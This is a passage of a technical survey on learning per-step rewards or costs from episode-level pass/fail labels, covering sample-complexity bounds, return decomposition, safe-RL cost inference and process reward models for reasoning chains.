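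With 20 steps there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and a failed episode rules out only one. Each label provides about 0.00002 bits of information, while identifying the combination takes 20 bits.

The proof compares two possible combinations. The labels can distinguish them only if the old episodes happen to include one of the two, and with $n$ episodes the probability of this is at most $2n/2^H$. Otherwise every label is the same in both cases, so the learner has to favour the wrong combination in at least one of them. A policy whose most likely action is wrong at even one step passes at most half the time, whereas the best policy always passes. Ren and Xie conclude that, for some combination, the expected shortfall is at least

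$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right).$$

If $n$ is at most $2^{H-2}$, the shortfall is at least 1/8. For $H = 20$, a learner therefore needs more than $2^{18}$, or 262,144, episodes to get the shortfall below 1/8.

The actual requirement is even higher. With 262,144 random episodes, there is a 78% chance that none passed, and then the learner can do little better than guess. By direct calculation, the expected shortfall for this lock is about 0.78, and reducing it to 1/8 takes about 2.2 million episodes. Letting the learner choose its own episodes wouldn't help much, since trying one combination after another takes about half a million attempts on average.

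By contrast, one episode with a label on every step would be enough. Each label shows whether the chosen action was right, and if it was wrong, the other one must be right. Twenty judgements about steps therefore replace more than a million judgements about episodes. Here step labels greatly reduce both the number of episodes and the number of judgements, whereas the rates under the sum rule implied a reduction only in episodes.

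### Accurate labels and useless policies

A classifier that always predicts "fail" needs no training data and is wrong about only one in 1,048,576 of the lock's random episodes, but it is useless for opening the lock.

A more conventional classifier would look for a combination that agrees with all the labels so far. The standard PAC bound for a finite set of candidates shows that about

$$\frac{\ln(2^{20}) + \ln(20)}{0.01} \approx 1{,}700$$

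episodes are enough to predict labels with 99% accuracy and 95% confidence. The combination it picks will almost certainly be wrong, though. A wrong combination mislabels just two of the million possible episodes: the one that it wrongly predicts will pass and the one that really does.

The classical theory and Ren and Xie's theorem are therefore consistent. The number of labels in the PAC bound is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and an $\varepsilon$ of 1% is far too large to rule out every wrong combination. That requires an $\varepsilon$ below $2^{-19}$, for which the same formula gives almost 9 million episodes. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the classical bounds grow slowly with the length of an episode, but the $\varepsilon$ needed to find a good policy can shrink exponentially as episodes get longer.

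The difference also shows up in coverage. The step-by-step measure $C(\pi^*)$ is only 2, as in the chain for sums, and that is good enough under the sum rule. Under the all-success rule, the learner needs to see the right steps together, and the best policy produces that sequence $2^{20}$ times as often as it appears in the old data.

The lock is an extreme case because random actions are terrible data for this task. With a better policy, episodes pass more often, and a single pass reveals the whole combination. If each action is right independently with a fixed probability, the average number of episodes per pass is:

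| Chance that each action is right | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 million | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 0.9 | 8 | 194 | 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right isn't in an exponential regime in practice, even over 100 steps. An agent that gets 90% right may be, and so may any agent on tasks near the limit of its ability. The M-Assumption of Jia and colleagues depends on the data in the same way. In the 20-step lock, a correct first action leads to a pass with probability $2^{-19}$, so the assumption holds only if $M$ is at least 524,287.

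A developer can check for a trivial classifier by measuring accuracy separately on passing and failing episodes. If 1% of episodes pass, a model that always predicts "fail" is 99% accurate overall but 0% accurate on passing episodes.

### Rules that restore polynomial rates

Ren and Xie also identify conditions under which the number of episodes stays polynomial. Let $G_t$ be the label that the steps from $t$ onwards would earn by themselves. The aggregation rule must work backwards through the episode in the form

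$$G_t = a(r_t)\,G_{t+1} + b(r_t),$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and neither function changes too abruptly. For a sum, $a$ is always 1 and $b(r_t) = r_t$. For the all-success rule, $a(r_t) = r_t$ and $b$ is always 0. If the learner's models are also rich enough to represent the true rewards and values, the main part of Ren and Xie's bound corresponds to

$$n \approx \frac{V^4 L^2 \left(\kappa H^2 C(\pi^*) + \chi H^4\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

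episodes. Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall of the policy, $V$ is the largest possible label and $L$ limits how fast $a$ and $b$ can change. The Reward Process Coefficient $\kappa$ measures how well labels hide differences between step rewards. The other coefficient, $\chi$, measures how much those differences shrink when the learner estimates the value of a step from the value of what follows.

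The rate is polynomial only if $\kappa$ and $\chi$ don't grow exponentially. The all-success rule has the required form, but in the lock $\kappa$ is at least $H \cdot 2^{H-1}$, which is more than 10 million for 20 steps. $\chi$ can be just as large. A mistake at one step changes the expected label only if the remaining steps might still succeed, so its effect shrinks as their chance of success falls. If that chance is always at least $v_{\min}$, then $\chi$ is at most $1/v_{\min}^2$.

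A less severe penalty greatly reduces the number of episodes needed. Suppose a wrong action in the 20-step lock multiplies the chance of passing by 0.9 instead of by 0. About 36% of random episodes then pass. An episode passes 37.7% of the time if a given action is right and 34.0% if it is wrong, and a few thousand episodes are enough to detect this difference. $\kappa$ falls to about 7, and $\chi$ is at most about 55.

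Even under this softer rule, $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the episode length $H$ if the penalty for each mistake stays fixed. At 100 steps, $\kappa$ is about 25,000. Avoiding this growth requires a penalty that shrinks as $H$ grows, so that an agent that makes many mistakes still has a reasonable chance of passing.

The theorem gives no guarantee for some familiar rules. The game-over rule is excluded because it changes abruptly when a reward reaches zero, although a smoothed version can qualify. A label equal to the best or worst step reward is excluded because taking a maximum or minimum isn't linear in the value of the later steps. Their exclusion doesn't prove that such rules always need exponentially many episodes.

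### How evidence about an early step fades

The lock requires every step to be right. In other tasks, later steps can correct a mistake or ruin good work, so the outcome may also carry little information about an early step. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) quantifies this effect for factory lines and chains of reasoning that pass or fail based only on their final state.

The analysis measures the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the chi-squared divergence:

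$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x \frac{(P(x) - Q(x))^2}{Q(x)} .$$

If an episode passes 60% of the time under $P$ and 50% under $Q$, the divergence is 0.04. Telling $P$ and $Q$ apart takes roughly $1/0.04 = 25$ episodes, up to a constant factor.

Suppose an agent is either on track or off track, and at each step it switches from one to the other with probability $s$. If two versions of an early step make the agent on track with probabilities that differ by $D$, the difference after one more step is $(1-2s)D$. The divergence depends on the square of the difference, so at most a fraction

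$$\eta = (1 - 2s)^2$$

of it survives each step. When $s$ is 2.6%, $\eta$ is about 0.9, and when $s$ is 8.2%, it is about 0.7.

Emadi's Signal Decay Bound applies the same reasoning to any chain of states in which at most a fraction $\eta$ of the divergence survives each step. Compare two hypotheses that differ only in how step $t$ behaves, and let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the states they produce immediately after it. There are $H - t$ steps left, so

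$$\chi^2_{\text{outcome}} \le \eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2 .$$

A test that uses only the final labels and rarely makes a mistake therefore needs at least about

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

episodes. The exact formula includes a factor slightly below 1 that depends on the permitted error.

To find how far back a given number of labels can reach, we solve for $H - t$. The inequality requires $n\,\Delta^2\,\eta^{H-t} \ge 1$, and taking logarithms gives

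$$H - t \le \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)} .$$

Emadi calls the right-hand side the critical horizon. With a million labels, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, it is $\ln(100{,}000)/\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 110 steps. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.7 reduces it to about 32 steps. Doubling the number of labels adds only 6.6 steps in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Testing a step 200 steps before the outcome at $\eta = 0.9$ would take about 14 billion labels.

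A small change in $\eta$ can determine whether final labels are enough. Emadi considers a 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. If $\eta = 0.85$, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so the process needs an intermediate check. If $\eta = 0.9$, the horizon is about 72 stages, and the process may not need one.

The same decay occurs in the lock, where an episode is either free of mistakes so far or already lost. If each later action is right with probability $p$, then $\eta = p$. With random actions, the evidence about the first step is halved 19 times, whereas with $p = 0.99$, about 83% of it remains. The decay depends on the agent that finishes the episodes as well as on the task. A step that is essential for a strong agent may look unimportant in data from a weak one.

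### What the critical horizon leaves out

The critical horizon limits what can be learned from labels, but it doesn't guarantee that steps within it are easy to evaluate. Emadi constructs cases in which the number of episodes given by the bound is enough, up to a constant, but the test in those cases compares two hypotheses specified in advance. A learner that has to choose among thousands of possible explanations needs more data.

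The limit on distant steps also doesn't apply to every learner, because the test uses only the final labels and most learners can read the episodes too. Suppose a booking agent sometimes enters the wrong date at step 3 of 200 and sometimes at step 190. A model that recognises a wrong date at either step can learn from the late mistakes that wrong dates lead to failure, and apply this to the early ones. The limit doesn't cover models that share what they learn across steps in this way.

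The same is true of the two-state chain if the learner can see whether the agent is on track. A million episodes of 200 steps contain about 200 million transitions, from which the learner can estimate the switching probability $s$ very accurately without any labels. It then needs only a few labels to learn that ending off track means failure. With both, it can calculate the value of being on track at step 3, even though step 3 is far beyond the critical horizon.

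This weakens one of Emadi's conclusions. In some experiments, value networks trained on outcomes have given nearly constant predictions for early steps, and Emadi argues that, under the model's assumptions, these predictions are statistically optimal given the available information. That may be right for a network that uses final labels to learn about each early step separately, but in other cases a better architecture or training method could still help.

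The estimate of $\eta$ is another weak point. Emadi treats different wordings of the same idea as a single abstract state and assumes that this state contains everything relevant to the next one. If it doesn't, we can add detail to the states until it does, but the added detail may preserve more evidence about the past. If a wrong figure stays in a chain of reasoning and always spoils the answer, the evidence of it doesn't fade, so $\eta = 1$ and the critical horizon is infinite.

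Emadi allows for small violations of this assumption, with a penalty of $2(H-t)\delta$ if each step deviates from the ideal model by at most $\delta$. For 50 steps and $\delta = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.1, measured as a difference in the probability of an outcome. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the bound on the signal after 50 steps is only 0.016, about a sixth of the penalty. Even a tiny violation could therefore make the bound much weaker, although Emadi describes such penalties as typically negligible.

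You can ignore a single faded step if you want to improve the current agent's pass rate, but not if you want to know whether that step was correct. At the critical horizon for a million labels, the divergence is about one in a million. If half of all episodes pass, this corresponds to a change of 0.05 percentage points in the pass rate.

### Why the sum rule is different

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that learning from totals is at most polynomially harder than learning from step rewards. A pass or fail that depends on the final state is also a total, with every step reward except the last equal to zero, so their theorem seems to conflict with Emadi's result. Emadi's answer is that the theorem needs moderate coverage, while in the setting of *The Critical Horizon* coverage gets exponentially worse as episodes get longer.

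That answer works for the lock because we can rewrite its label as a sum by adding a memory of whether any action has been wrong and giving a reward of 1 at the end if none has. The best policy always earns this reward, but random actions earn it on average once in $2^{20}$ episodes. Adding the memory therefore raises $C(\pi^*)$ from 2 to $2^{20}$. The theorem for sums still holds, but its bound is now exponential too.

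In the two-state chain, the data include both states at every step, so poor coverage isn't the explanation. The theorem for sums applies there, and the number of episodes needed for a good policy is polynomial. This is compatible with Emadi's bound, which applies to a test that ignores the observed transitions. The learner in the theorem uses the labels only to find out which final states are good, and gets the rest from those transitions.

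If every step adds its own reward to the label, the evidence doesn't weaken in the same way. In the chain that Ren and Xie used for sums, choosing the better action raises the expected label by the same amount at step 1 as at step 50. Later rewards add noise but don't shrink the first step's contribution.

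## How is a step-reward model trained on episode scores?

In control tasks with scored episodes, the usual procedure builds the sum rule into the model. A neural network takes in one step at a time and outputs a predicted reward $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$. The program adds up the predictions for an episode, compares the total with the score $G_i$, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error over all $N$ episodes:

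$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(G_i - \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\hat r(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})\Big)^2 .$$

After training, the developer can use the network to score single steps, including steps from new episodes.

Since a sum sends the same correction to every step in an episode, the predictions come apart only because steps recur in different episodes. Take the episodes AB, BC and AC again, with scores 3, 5 and 4, and start all three predictions at 0. A simple version of the procedure goes through the episodes in turn and splits each error equally between the two steps. AB falls short by 3, so A and B both rise to 1.5. BC then falls short by 3.5, so B rises to 3.25 and C to 1.75. Repeating this gives:

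| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 1.88 | 3.25 | 2.13 |
| After two passes | 1.17 | 2.53 | 2.83 |
| After three passes | 1.00 | 2.18 | 3.00 |
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A neural network also tends to give similar predictions for similar steps, so the procedure can work even if no step ever recurs exactly.

### Scoring the steps or scoring a summary

Multiple-instance researchers call this an instance-space model because it scores the instances and then combines the scores. An embedding-space model instead condenses the whole bag into one list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the bag's label from it. The embedding can record how steps interact, but the model doesn't score individual steps, so the developer has to extract step rewards afterwards.

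Early and colleagues compared the two approaches on tasks where a step's reward depends on earlier events. Three of their four models therefore contain a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers after each item. This list serves as the hidden state $h_t$. All four models begin with a feature extractor, which turns a state and action into a list of features, and end with a head network, which outputs a single number.

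| Model | Input to the head network | Output of the head network |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | Features of the current step | Step reward |
| Embedding LSTM | Hidden state after the last step | Return |
| Instance LSTM | Hidden state after each step | Step reward |
| Instance LSTM with skip connection | Hidden state after each step and features of the current step | Step reward |

To get step rewards out of the embedding LSTM, the researchers feed the hidden state after each step into the head network, as if the episode had ended there. This gives a series of partial returns $\hat g_1, \hat g_2, \ldots, \hat g_T$, and the step rewards are the differences between them:

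$$\hat r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}, \qquad \hat g_0 = 0 .$$

Training compares only $\hat g_T$ with a label, so the earlier partial returns are ambiguous in the same way as the prefix-based scores described above.

The skip connection passes the current step's features directly to the head network, so the LSTM's hidden state needs to carry only the relevant history. In the plain instance LSTM, which has no skip connection, the hidden state must also hold everything that matters about the current step. The researchers limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew that two were enough to describe the history in all their tasks.

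### Five tasks with something missing from the state

In four of the tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the state contains only its position. The reward comes from a treasure zone, but the position alone doesn't determine how much the zone pays:

- **Timer:** each step in the zone costs 1 during the first half of the episode and earns 1 during the second.
- **Moving:** each step in the zone earns 1, but the zone moves left and right.
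- **Key:** the zone pays 1 per step only if the agent has already collected a key elsewhere.
- **Charger:** each step in a separate charging zone adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to 1, and the treasure zone pays the current charge at every step. Charging for longer raises the pay but leaves less time to collect it.

The fifth task modifies Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of a landing craft. The craft has to spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover above it. Episodes last up to 500 steps.

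All the labels were synthetic. For each of the four navigation tasks, the researchers generated episodes with random actions and kept 5,000 of them, limiting how many could have similar outcomes. In Timer, for example, at most 10 episodes could have the same number of treasure steps before and after the switch. The 9,762 Lunar Lander episodes came from training runs of agents that had access to the true reward.

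This selection favours the models. It ensures that steps occur in many different combinations, which the rank condition requires. But it relies on hidden information, so a developer with a log of scored episodes couldn't balance the data this way.

### Accurate returns from inaccurate step rewards

The researchers tested each model on held-out episodes. These are its mean squared errors in predicting returns, averaged over ten training runs, or over the best five of ten for Lunar Lander:

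| Return error | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Instance LSTM with skip connection | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

The errors in the step rewards are quite different. The Lunar Lander column is in units of $10^{-5}$:

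| Reward error | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Embedding LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Instance LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Instance LSTM with skip connection | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

The instance LSTM with a skip connection has the lowest reward error on every task. The embedding LSTM predicts returns best on Key and Lunar Lander, but its step rewards are often useless. In Timer, its predicted returns are typically off by about 1.8 and its step rewards by about 10, although every true step reward is −1, 0 or 1. The step-reward error varies widely between training runs, with a standard error of 60 on the mean squared error of 101.8.

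Scoring steps directly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Timer, the plain instance LSTM has about one eighteenth of the memoryless network's return error, yet its step rewards are no better. In Lunar Lander, the skip connection model has a return error of 0.501, compared with 2.297 for the memoryless network, but its reward error is 7.365 compared with 7.484, a difference far smaller than the standard errors of about 1. A developer without step labels can compute only the return error, which in these cases would not show how little the step rewards had improved.

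The Lunar Lander figures are also optimistic, because Early and colleagues chose the five runs with the lowest reward error. A developer who had only episode scores couldn't do that, but could have spotted most of the rejected runs because their return error got stuck at about 2.1. The stuck models predicted many negative rewards and compensated with positive rewards that were too large. The researchers knew, though not from the episode scores, that no step in the task has a negative reward. They had already changed the output layer to discourage negative predictions, which immediately improved all three LSTM models.

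### Agents trained on the learned rewards

The agents then learned with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each reward model supplied the step rewards and its hidden state, which was added to the agent's observations. The hidden state was essential, since agents that received the true rewards without it did poorly.

Among the learned models, the one with the skip connection produced the best agents. They beat agents given the true rewards and hidden states on only two tasks, Timer and Lunar Lander. The difference in Lunar Lander came mainly from hovering, for which these agents earned around 200 points at their peak, while agents trained on the other two LSTM models almost never earned any.

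In plots of the best Lunar Lander model, the predicted reward is higher in the upper half of the hover zone, where the craft is less likely to drop out by accident, although the true reward is the same throughout the zone. The model also gives small rewards along the way from the pad to the zone and small penalties near the edges of the map, where the episode would end. These errors in the recovered rewards probably help the agent, but the experiment can't confirm this because the agents also received the learned hidden state, which may be easier to use than the true one.

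Other errors could mislead an agent. The researchers wrote a test episode for the Key task in which the agent goes to the treasure without the key and stays there. The true return is 0, but the best model's hidden state gradually drifted into the region that represents having the key. The researchers suspect that few training episodes showed a long stay in the treasure zone without the key, so the model came to treat a long stay as evidence of having it. Held-out episodes with the same gap would be unlikely to reveal this error.

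### Return decomposition

Reinforcement learning researchers had already used differences between predictions, mainly to help agents learn faster when the reward arrives late. The best-known method is RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019), which trains an LSTM to predict the final return from every prefix and uses the change in the prediction at each step as that step's reward (*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, 2026). RUDDER also trains its LSTM with an auxiliary loss at every prefix, which Early and colleagues do not use for their embedding LSTM.

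The auxiliary loss resolves the ambiguity in a particular way. To minimise squared error at every prefix, the model has to predict the average final return of episodes that begin with that prefix. Let $q(s_t, a_t)$ be the expected return after an action under the current policy. *RREDCoT* (2026), which adapts the method to segments of a language model's reasoning, restates the ideal redistributed reward as

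$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t] = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) .$$

The change in predicted return measures credit rather than reward. If the predicted return in the Key task is 10 at the start and 40 once the agent has the key, collecting the key is valued at 30, although its true reward is 0. A developer may find credit more useful, but it depends on the agent's behavior. If the agent always collects the key, the predicted return is already about 40 at the start, so collecting the key is valued at almost 0.

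Randomized return decomposition, from 2022, is closer to the basic procedure. It predicts step rewards directly but estimates each episode's total from a random sample of steps, so training on long episodes takes less computation.

### Step costs from unsafe episodes

Several recent methods apply these ideas to safety, where the label shows that an episode went wrong and the developer wants a cost for each step. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER to episodes that a monitor stopped at the first unsafe step. The stop shows where the violation happened but not which earlier actions led to it. A model predicts from each prefix whether the episode will end in a violation, and a rise in the prediction becomes a step cost. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the label.

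Gelo and colleagues tested their method on simulated highway driving and a robot arm, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each and a program as the monitor. Training on the redistributed costs reduced violations roughly fivefold without a statistically significant loss of return. They also prove that redistribution leaves the best safe policy unchanged, however inaccurate the model is. Because the result holds even for an inaccurate model, it is not evidence that the costs fall on the right steps. They warn that their method identifies risky situations rather than the actions that cause violations.

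Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, replace the sum with a product. Their model predicts for each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and the probability that the episode is still acceptable after $T$ steps is

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T .$$

Factors of 0.98, 0.2 and 0.95 give a probability of 0.19, mostly because of the second step. Taking $-\log p_t$ as the cost of a step turns the product into a sum, so the developer can use it with standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. Since no factor exceeds 1, a later step cannot undo a violation.

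In the main tests, an episode became unacceptable when its total cost passed 25, but the learner was given neither the costs nor the limit. Agents trained with TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 simulated control tasks, whereas agents trained with a simpler method and the same information did so on 5. However, the learner had more than one label per episode, because the program also labelled prefixes at intervals of 5 or 20 steps.

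Low and colleagues also compared the learned step costs with the true ones, which few of these studies do. The learned costs were low where the true cost was zero and peaked near the step where the total passed the limit. That step changed the label, but it is no worse than the costly steps before it. The researchers therefore describe the learned costs as substitutes that are useful for control, and don't claim to have recovered the true ones.

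Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, use multiple-instance learning explicitly, but their bags are sets of episodes. They start with 50 episodes known to be unsafe and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled episodes are safe, a random bag of $K$ contains at least one safe episode with probability

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^K .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 128$, the probability is above 0.99999. The model predicts a cost between 0 and 1 for every step, adds up the costs in each episode and averages the totals over the bag. Training pushes the average for a bag of unsafe episodes above that for a bag of unlabelled ones. A policy then learns to imitate the unlabelled episodes, giving less weight to those with a high predicted cost.

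The table shows how much more cost the resulting policies incurred than a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. The last column gives the lowest figure among four alternative methods.

| Task | SafeMIL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 1.19 | 6.91 |
| Swimmer-Velocity | 10.16 | 60.43 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.86 | 25.68 |
| Point-Goal1 | 5.61 | 10.33 |
| Point-Circle2 | 39.18 | 4.83 |
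| Point-Button1 | −10.26 | −15.41 |

SafeMIL is safer on the first four tasks, by a wide margin on three of them, and less safe on the last two. The experiments don't compare the learned step costs with the simulator's.

One sensitivity test suggests that the costs may reflect which steps are more common in the unsafe data, rather than credit assignment. In practice, the bags contain short excerpts instead of whole episodes, and in Swimmer-Velocity, single-step excerpts worked about as well as excerpts of 5 or 10 steps. With single steps, the model only has to learn this difference in frequency, so it would also give a high cost to a harmless action that often accompanies unsafe behaviour.

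*OSIL* (2026) also learns from unsafe episodes without step labels. Its cost model estimates how likely a step is to be part of unsafe behaviour, and the policy learns to earn reward while keeping this cost low.

### Noisy labels and human raters

Early and colleagues had no human labels, so they imitated human error by randomly swapping up to half of the labels between episodes in the four navigation tasks. The model with the skip connection remained the most accurate in most cases. On every measure except reward error in Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as the memoryless network trained on clean labels.

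This is encouraging when raters' errors are careless mistakes, which are unrelated to what happens in an episode and tend to average out, but not when the errors come from habits that raters share, such as the peak-end rule.

Later studies have used labels from people, though on a small scale. For TraCeS, a person watched a simulated two-legged runner and recorded whether it fell within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labels in each of three training runs, and the person then judged 10 new episodes per run. The runner stayed up in 20 of 30 episodes with TraCeS, compared with 15 and 10 for the two alternatives. These numbers are too small to rank the methods firmly, and a fall is unusually easy to judge.

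Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, tested a method for ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Adding up step rewards to match a rating directly would be awkward, because a rating of 4 needn't mean twice as much as a rating of 2. Their model still predicts step rewards and adds them up, but it then ranks the totals of several excerpts, one from each rating class, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

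$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} \approx 0.67 .$$

Ordinary ranks change in whole-number steps and so provide no useful gradient for training. The method uses a smooth approximation of them instead.

Eight people each rated 100 excerpts from one or both of two simulated robot tasks. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to excerpts with similar true returns. Even so, agents trained on rewards learned from these ratings improved faster and collected more reward than agents trained with an earlier rating method, and did only slightly worse than agents trained using simulated ratings.

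The study measured success by the environment's own reward, so it shows that human ratings can train a good policy, but not that the step rewards are right. Kharyal and colleagues also prove that, with noise-free ratings, a reward function minimizes their loss if and only if it puts the rating classes in the right order, however it divides the credit among the steps.

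## How are wrong steps found from pass or fail labels on chains of reasoning?

When a language model solves a maths problem step by step, a program can easily label the chain pass or fail by comparing its final answer with the known one. Finding where a failed chain went wrong requires a process reward model, which scores each step or each prefix. Several methods train such a model from pass-or-fail labels alone.

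The crudest method gives every step the label of the whole chain, and *FreePRM* (2025) starts from such labels. If a five-step chain first goes wrong at step 3, its prefixes should be labelled (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), where 1 means that the prefix contains an error. Copying the chain's label gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If the any-error rule holds, the only mistakes are correct prefixes labelled as containing an error, as in Blum and Kalai's reduction. FreePRM lets its model put some probability on a buffer between "correct" and "incorrect", which absorbs part of this noise. Other methods try to identify which steps the chain's label fits.

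### Continuing the chain from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judge a step by whether it can still lead to the right answer. To label step 3, for example, they cut the chain off after it and have another model, the completer, finish the chain several times. The soft label is the share of these continuations that end in the right answer. The hard label is 1, meaning good, if at least one does, and 0 otherwise. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a probability by random sampling.

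The researchers labelled 160 steps by hand to check the results. With 4 continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time, but agreement fell with more continuations. They attributed this to false positives, which a simple calculation makes plausible. If the completer reaches the right answer from a wrong prefix 5% of the time, that prefix gets the hard label "good" with a probability of 19% for 4 continuations, 34% for 8 and 96% for 64. Too few continuations cause the opposite mistake. With 4 continuations, a sound prefix with a 10% chance of success gets the label "bad" 66% of the time.

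Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. But they converge on the completer's success rate, which isn't the same as correctness. A sound first step on a hard problem may lead to the right answer only once in 50 attempts, and a wrong step may often lead there if the completer corrects the mistake or never uses the faulty result. A sound step can also lower the success rate, such as by committing the chain to a valid method that the completer often gets wrong.

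The labels therefore depend on the completer. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced better labels, and that a completer did much worse if its training data left out the test questions. A step may be labeled "bad" just because the rest of the problem was too hard for the completer.

The method also takes a lot of computation. A ten-step chain with 8 continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses a binary search to test fewer prefixes. It first tests the prefix that ends halfway through a failed chain. If any continuation succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. Finding the first error in a 16-step chain then takes 4 tests instead of 16. However, if even one continuation from a wrong prefix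 happens to reach the right answer, the search moves to the wrong half and never returns.

### Scoring steps by log-probability ratios

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid continuations altogether. They start with a language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and train a copy of it, $\pi_\theta$. The reward for a response $y$ with steps $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

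$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} .$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant and $y_{<t}$ are the steps before $y_t$. Training uses only the verdicts and raises $r(y)$ for passing responses and lowers it for failing ones. The score of a step is its term in the sum. With $\beta = 0.05$, a step that is half as likely under the trained copy as under the original scores $0.05 \log 0.5 \approx -0.035$. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit process reward model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for any method that works without step labels, including FreePRM.

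The sum $q_t$ of the first $t$ terms has a precise meaning. Take a prefix and average the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all the ways in which the original model might continue it. The original model's probabilities for the continuations cancel, and the copy's probabilities add up to 1, so only the ratio for the prefix remains. Hence

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\big] .$$

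The partial sum is thus a kind of average of the rewards that may follow. It approaches the ordinary average, like a soft Monte Carlo label, as $\beta$ grows, and the reward of the best continuation, like a hard label, as $\beta$ approaches 0. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a value in between may avoid the faults of both. But with their choice of $\beta = 0.05$, the partial sum can still be close to the best continuation's reward. If a prefix leads equally often to a response worth 0 and to one worth −1, its partial sum is −0.035, while the average is −0.5.

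A step's score is the change in this partial sum. It measures whether the step made the chain more likely to pass, not whether the step was correct.

The formula holds for every $\pi_\theta$, including an untrained one, so it guarantees only that the partial sums fit the model's own rewards for complete responses, not that the scores are good. Jia and colleagues also object that, because the reward is a sum, a failed chain pushes the scores of all its steps down equally, including those before the error.

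Yuan and colleagues tested their models by best-of-$N$ selection, in which a generator writes $N$ solutions to each problem and the reward model picks one. They used 500 competition problems, three generators and values of $N$ up to 64. Their best version picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their implementation of Math-Shepherd, which needed at least 40 times as much computation. A single solution from each generator was correct 39.1% of the time on average.

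In one control experiment, scoring solutions with the original model's log-probabilities, without any training on verdicts, gave 45.8%. More than half of the improvement was therefore available without that training. And best-of-N selection tests only whether the model prefers correct solutions, not whether it finds the wrong steps in incorrect ones.

### Why maximum pooling collapsed

Jia and colleagues predict correctness directly. Their model reads a chain once and outputs, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that the chain so far contains an error. It then pools these probabilities to predict the chain's pass or fail label.

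Maximum pooling can fail to locate the first wrong step, even though the any-error rule is itself a maximum. For the five-step chain with an error at step 3, the maximum is 1 for the true labels (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and also for (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The loss is the same for both, and the second set of labels is easier to learn because the last prefix alone is enough to determine the verdict.

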